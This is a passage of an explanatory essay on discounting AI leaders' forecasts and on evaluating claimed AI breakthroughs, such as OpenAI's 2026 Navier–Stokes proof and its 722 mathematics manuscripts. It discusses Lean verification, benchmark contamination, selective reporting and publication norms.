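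Discounting a forecast by its past errors also assumes that its remaining predictions will be off by as much. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its jump to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their model put the jump between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Todd offers a cruder rule for predictions by the heads of AI companies, which is to multiply the predicted wait by between one and three. Events they said were six months away tended to happen in six to 18 months. He worked this out after the fact from memorable cases, so it is only a rule of thumb.

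Such a multiplier should include forecasts that haven't come true yet. Suppose a chief executive has made four forecasts. Three came true after one, two and three times the promised wait, and the fourth is still open after four times the promised wait. The median is 2 without the open forecast and 2.5 with it, however long it ends up taking, though no multiplier could correct that forecast if it never comes true.

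### Amodei on code and Hinton on radiologists

A forecast can get the direction of change right but the date wrong, or it can get the direction wrong. These errors call for different corrections.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone produced. The available figures mostly concern his own company, which is the kindest place to test the claim:

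| When | AI-written code at Anthropic | Months after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Outside researchers doubt that it has reached 90% | 7 |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%", according to the head of Claude Code | 10 |
| June 2026 | 80% of production code | 15 |
| September 2026 | Over 90% of code contributions | 18 |

The October entry comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the January one from Fortune (2026), and the June one from Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. The speakers were almost certainly measuring different things, since the share can't really have fallen by 20 points in the spring. It's also unclear what the September figure measures. It comes from the document Anthropic filed to sell shares, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026)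 notes that the document doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

Amodei therefore missed the date. If the January figure is right, reaching 90% took at most ten months, less than twice his outer limit of six. By the September figure, it could have taken as long as 18 months, three times his limit and at the slow end of Todd's range. For code in general, he probably missed by more. But he was right about the direction, and the change he described came quickly by ordinary standards. In April 2026, Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) said that the prediction had "failed utterly" and concluded that executives like him have no valuable insights to share. It was right about the date, but a reader who dismissed the forecast altogether would have been badly surprised by September.

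In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The AI Forecast Ledger lists this as a miss with a 2021 deadline, and the ten years have now passed too. The forecast was partly right, since programs did get much better at recognizing images, but the career advice was wrong. Hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists, whose work involves much more than looking at scans.

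Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been bad even with a longer timeline. Tripling his five years gives 2031, and a medical student who heard that forecast in 2016 would still have chosen another specialty. It is more useful to separate the claim about what the machine can do from the claim about what employers will do with it, and to discount the second much more heavily.

### Short records and new subjects

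The AI Forecast Ledger's record of one success in five forecasts is too small to show precisely how much to discount such claims. Forecasters with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72% could plausibly produce it. The State of AI Report's record of 33 successes in 69 gives a narrower range of roughly 36% to 60%.

A simple way to handle a short record is to blend it with a base rate. If a forecaster got k of n forecasts right, the base rate is b, and the base rate deserves as much weight as m forecasts, then

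adjusted success rate = (k + m × b) / (n + m)

If b is 48% and m is 10, a forecaster with four successes in five gets (4 + 4.8)/15, or 59%, instead of 80%. One with 80 successes in 100 gets 77%. Choosing m requires judging how much forecasters differ from one another, so trying a few values is worthwhile.

A forecaster's record in one subject is also a poor guide to their accuracy in another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in written notes and then act as agents. Its political and cultural forecasts mostly failed, including a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern so far. It predicted that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but those companies still compete with one another.

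Company leaders have also had trouble predicting AI's effect on the economy. Amodei had warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs were at risk, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that whole categories of work could disappear. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* quotes Altman as "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs would be gone by then. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time, so the two men may have softened their tone partly for investors. But researchers at Yale had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI, which suggests the earlier warnings were at least premature.

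Even within one subject, skill at forecasting a few years ahead may reveal little about skill at forecasting decades ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate people were on the settled questions in its 2022 tournament with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. The results therefore don't yet show whose view of the distant risks to trust.

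The blending formula can account for this by scaling down the record first. If 100 forecasts about benchmarks, 80 of them successful, seem worth about five forecasts about politics, they count as four successes out of five, and the forecaster's adjusted success rate on politics falls from 77% to 59%.

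## Judging a claimed breakthrough

A good track record doesn't prove the next claim, and a bad one doesn't refute it. Anyone can start checking an achievement claim the day it appears, so there is less need to rely on the claimant's reputation. OpenAI made three large claims about mathematics within a year, and they turned out very differently:

- In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". It had found solutions that other people had already published.
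- On September 8, 2026, the company released a proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem.
- On October 6, 2026, it released 722 manuscripts on hundreds of open problems, and withdrew three of them the next day.

Five questions separate these cases, and a reader could have asked four of them on the day of each announcement.

| | Erdős problems | Navier–Stokes | 722 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
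| What exactly is claimed? | "Found solutions", which can mean two things | Breakdown of a fluid under an outside force | Full or partial results in 372 groups |
| Is it new? | No | Yes | Varies, and specialists are still reading |
| How many attempts were there? | Unclear | Six prize problems and a few others | About 4,000 problems |
| Who or what checked it? | Apparently nobody | A computer | A computer, for about 42% of main results |
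| What changed afterwards? | The whole claim collapsed | The theorem stood | Three withdrawn and 14 revised in a day |

### What exactly is claimed

Weil described the ten problems as "open for decades" and mentioned progress on eleven more, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, had missed, but most readers took "found solutions" to mean that it had worked out proofs. Such searches are useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considered them the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Readers could have discovered their mistake by asking to see one of the ten proofs.

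The Navier–Stokes claim was much more precise. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call blowup.

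The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements as an answer:

| Statement | Outside force | Space | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Unbounded | Smooth flows stay smooth forever |
| B | None | Repeating | Smooth flows stay smooth forever |
| C | Allowed if smooth | Unbounded | Some flow breaks down |
| D | Allowed if smooth | Repeating | Some flow breaks down |

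OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of statements C and D of the problem. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the theorem that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force acting only in a bounded region for a limited time takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed while its energy stays finite.

This settles the official problem but leaves A and B open, because a fluid that breaks down when something pushes it might never do so when left alone. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people mean the versions without a force when they refer to "the Navier–Stokes problem". So a headline saying that AI had solved Navier–Stokes would be literally true but would mislead many readers, as would a 1996 headline saying that Deep Blue had beaten the world champion.

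Allowing a force doesn't make the problem easy, because the force has to stay smooth even at the moment when the speed becomes infinite. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, give a readable account of how the proof manages this. The flow is a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up. Write s for the time left before the breakdown and δ for a fixed positive number smaller than 1/200. In their scaling, the core of the vortex has

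width ∝ s^(1/2), length ∝ s^((1−δ)/2), speed ∝ s^(−(1+δ)/2)

The energy of the core is proportional to the speed squared times the volume, so

energy ∝ s^(−(1+δ)) × s × s^((1−δ)/2) = s^((1−3δ)/2)

Each time the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the speed rises slightly more than tenfold, but the core shrinks so much that its energy falls almost tenfold. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy. The vortex alone doesn't quite satisfy the equations, and making up the difference directly would take an infinitely strong force. The proof instead adds rapid ripples whose average effect cancels most of the difference, corrects the smaller errors the ripples introduce, and repeats the process until only a smooth force remains.

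The results in the October 2026 release were harder to count. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, each of its 372 groups can contain a main result, companion arguments and alternative proofs. Some groups report full solutions and others only progress, so "AI solves 372 problems" would be an overstatement. "AI makes 722 discoveries" would overstate the results much more, because it would also count companion arguments and alternative proofs as separate discoveries.

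### Whether the result is new

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misinterpretation", since "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a solution. One email to him could have prevented the episode. For more obscure questions, there may be no such person to ask, and earlier solutions can turn up late, as they did in the Gemini study.

The Navier–Stokes theorem was new, but others had used its general approach before. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing that a carefully shaped smooth push could make a fluid break down, according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then used such a push to prove blowup for the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. They published shortly before OpenAI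 did, and Tao wrote that extending their work to Navier–Stokes looked feasible.

Buckmaster said OpenAI had turned to the problem only after hearing about his work with Alpöge. The two had spent nearly a year on it, with much help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster said he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and got no answer. He also said OpenAI had twice asked him to drop Alpöge as a co-author. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

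OpenAI confirms part of this account. It says it began on September 1 after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realized that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It also notes that the proofs differ a lot, and that its Euler result needed no outside force, which makes it stronger than theirs.

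This affects how much the theorem shows about AI working alone, though not whether the theorem is true. Knowing that a problem is probably within reach, and roughly which version to try, helps a great deal. OpenAI says it gave all four versions to different agents, so it may not have needed a hint about which one to try. Outsiders can't tell what, if anything, the model learned from the drafts without seeing its training data.

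The October manuscripts raise a different problem with novelty. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. If nobody has asked a question before, answering it is new but not necessarily important. The same release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s, and a count of results gives these the same weight as the obscure questions.

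### Counting the attempts

OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to produce the 372 groups. If each group counts as one problem, the rate is about 9%. This is only a rough success rate because it includes partial progress, which makes it too high. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published only the results it judged significant enough, so the rate also leaves out any minor problems the model solved.

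Counting the failures also raises the computing time per result. OpenAI said the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If the failures took just as long, each published group took 3 × 4,000/372, or about 32 hours. That is still remarkably little for research mathematics, but it is more than ten times the figure OpenAI gave.

Two months earlier OpenAI had released ten results and said that it had spent less than $2,000 on each. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Counting failures, each success would have cost up to $4,000 if the company had tried 20 problems at that price, and up to $200,000 if it had tried 1,000. Without that number, a reader couldn't tell whether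 the model was extremely capable or only moderately capable with a large budget.

OpenAI's agents started on all six open Millennium problems, including Navier–Stokes, and a few others. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Summarizing this as one success in six attempts would be misleading, because the other five problems never got the same effort. After the agents had solved the Euler problem, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, where up to 10,000 worked at once.

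The number of attempts behind a result matters less when the checking is better. If a computer has verified a proof, the proof is right whether it came from one attempt or a million. If the only check is a quick human reading, more attempts mean more wrong answers that look right, and the Bayes' rule arithmetic for the Gemini study applies.

### What a computer check covers

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, accepting a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Unlike a language model, the kernel follows fixed rules, so fluent writing doesn't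 affect its result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The nonprofit that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day.

A successful check establishes only the statement that someone wrote in Lean, so a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to compare that statement with the question people care about. This is manageable because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

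A mismatch needn't involve dishonesty. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) studies Navier–Stokes without an outside force, and Lean has verified all of its implications. But as the paper states, nothing in its Lean code represents the Navier–Stokes equations. The code proves facts about sequences of numbers and functions of time, and only the assumptions connect those facts to fluids. A reader who sees "Navier–Stokes" and "verified in Lean" together could easily conclude that a computer has checked a result about fluids.

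People can also disagree about whether a genuine breakthrough solves the stated problem. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that this part of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of outside physicists later released the Lean code with its own assessment, which affirmed the result. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the prize problem doesn't accept the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved unless the proof also establishes further properties. Computer checking can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the prize requires rather than about a step in the proof.

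A second gap can open between the Lean proof and the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this first with a school-level example. They asked a GPT-6 model to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof relied on an incorrect factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had therefore verified the theorem but not the written proof, which was still wrong.

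Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found similar differences. In one step, the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the Lean code needs five, so the Lean result is weaker and its proof is somewhat different. In another step, both the estimate and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper contains a mistake, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

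The differences don't matter if you only want to know whether statement C is true, but they do if you want to build on an estimate from the paper, because the computer may never have checked that estimate. Lei and Ren offer some reassurance because they worked through the argument in detail and wrote it up, though they changed some steps.

About 42% of the main results in the October release came with Lean proofs. If each group has one main result, about 216 have no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs, and that seems right.

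### What first-day corrections can show

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on October 7 all failed because of one sign error. It invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two had used the same construction. The company also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That gives two rates:

- withdrawn: 3/722, or about 0.4%
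- withdrawn or revised: 17/722, or about 2.4%

The second figure mixes minor and major problems, since one of the revisions only corrected an outdated citation. Neither figure is an estimate of how many manuscripts contain errors, because after one day readers had probably found only a tiny share of them. If they had found 5% of the faulty manuscripts, three withdrawals would imply about 60 faulty ones. If they had found 1%, the total would be about 300. The three withdrawn manuscripts also shared a single error, which makes any estimate based on them even rougher.

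Reading the papers was slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified. It's unclear who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts. If an internal audit found it, the first-day figures are almost no evidence of what outside readers would find.

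There is a better way to estimate the total, which ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams read all the manuscripts independently. The first finds 12 faulty ones, the second finds 10, and four are on both lists. The second team caught four of the first team's 12, or a third, so it probably caught about a third of all the faulty manuscripts. The total is then about 30:

estimated total = 12 × 10/4 = 30

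Together the teams have found 18 errors, so an estimated 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

A correction isn't necessarily a bad sign. If a collection of 722 research papers had no corrections, it would more likely mean that nobody had read them than that they were all correct. OpenAI attached notices to the withdrawn manuscripts and promised to keep earlier versions public, so anybody can see what changed. In October 2025, its researchers admitted their mistake but deleted most of the posts, which made the record harder to follow.

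### Where the memory of 2025 misleads

Anyone who remembered the Erdős posts had reason to be suspicious of OpenAI in September 2026. Bubeck, who defended the company over Navier–Stokes, had also used the phrase "found solutions" in 2025, although he knew what GPT-5 had really done. But dismissing the Navier–Stokes result for that reason would have meant being wrong about one of the biggest results in the history of AI. Unlike the 2025 claim, which was a social media post with no new proof behind it, the 2026 claim came with an exact theorem and a Lean file that other people could run.

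There had been signs that the old lesson was becoming outdated. Dataconomy reported in early 2026 that 15 problems on Bloom's website had changed from "open" to "solved" since December, with AI credited in 11 of them. In May an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Mentat's *The redemption proof* notes that Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI seven months earlier, put his name on the paper verifying the disproof.

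The sceptic's suspicion would have been more useful on September 21, when OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but didn't say which ones. Nobody outside the company could check the claim, so it made sense to withhold judgment. Calling the claim false would have been a mistake, since OpenAI published the manuscripts two weeks later.

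The Navier–Stokes success could mislead people in the other direction, toward accepting too much. It showed that the model was extremely capable, which made the October manuscripts more believable, but it didn't establish that any particular proof was correct without a Lean check. By the next day, at least three of the 722 manuscripts had turned out to be wrong, so anyone who had accepted them all because of that success was mistaken.

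### Claims without proofs

Most claims about AI come with nothing like a Lean file. Benchmark scores are the usual evidence, and they can mislead if a model has seen the questions before. If a model would solve a share a of the questions honestly, and has memorized the answers to a share q of them, its score is

q + (1 − q) × a

If a model can solve 20% of a benchmark's problems without memorized answers, but has memorized the answers to a quarter of them, it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40%, twice what it would score without memorization.

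The usual defense against leaked answers is to keep some questions secret. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (18%) and ten of the 20 it couldn't (50%). Leaked answers should have produced the opposite pattern, so this is good evidence against a large leak, though not conclusive, because the secret problems may have been easier. Testing models from companies that never had access to either set would help, since a similar gap in their scores would have to come from the problems themselves.

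An honestly reported score can still be wrong if the benchmark contains errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 update fixed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from before and after the update aren't directly comparable.

Selective reporting is harder to detect from outside. First Proof, a test of ten research questions set up by mathematicians, shows how many failures it could hide. Public AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them, according to The Sociable. In its entry, OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Choosing the best attempt is a fair way to find out whether a model can ever solve a problem, but it doesn't show how often the model would solve it for an ordinary user. For the next round, the organizers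 declined offers to test companies' internal models and had 30 mathematicians referee the answers over two days, Harvard FAS reports. They gave up measuring the most advanced systems so that other people could reproduce the results.

A scientific discovery made in a database is harder still to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The same questions apply:

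- **What is claimed?** The agents identified a system that looks like CRISPR. Nobody knew as of early October what it does, so comparisons with CRISPR's usefulness were premature.
- **Is it new?** CNN (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying.
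- **How much did the agents do?** Mestre thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. A full record of the prompts would help answer this.
- **Who checked it?** No program can do for an enzyme what Lean does for a theorem. Other laboratories have to make the enzymes and test them, which takes months.

Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Its denial is firmer than OpenAI's about Buckmaster's drafts, but outsiders can't verify either one. It's reasonable to believe that the agents found something real, but to be much less sure that they found it first or that it will be useful.

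### How mathematicians want companies to publish

The most detailed proposals come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine prominent mathematicians and physicists who take no payment for the work. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. They collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians before publishing AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on September 29, a week before OpenAI released its manuscripts. If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to publish it in the normal way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. It has a separate list for results that nobody yet understands, and OpenAI's release followed it only in part:

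| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Did so for ten of 372 groups |
| Give the time taken and the cost | Gave estimates of computing used |
| Formalize proofs, or state clearly which lack it | Formalized about 42% of main results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Gave the total attempted, but no list of failures |
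| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository |

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would take little effort, since the company already knows which ones they are, and it would show mathematicians where the model is weak. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have cut the initial release by more than half and might have avoided the next day's embarrassment.

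AGMAI went further and asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI ignored that request. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard later that month, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) instead recommends lasting partnerships with AI companies. It also recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the work.

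Some of these demands conflict. In early October, mathematicians complained that OpenAI had published too much before anyone understood it. Later that month, when the company gave its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof to a committee of physicists for review before release, mathematicians complained about secrecy. AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, to write them up properly first, and to pay for the work of understanding them afterwards. A company could meet most of these demands by publishing the exact theorem and the Lean proof immediately, and the readable paper when it is ready. Readers would then know from the start what the company had proved, even if it took them years to understand why it is true.
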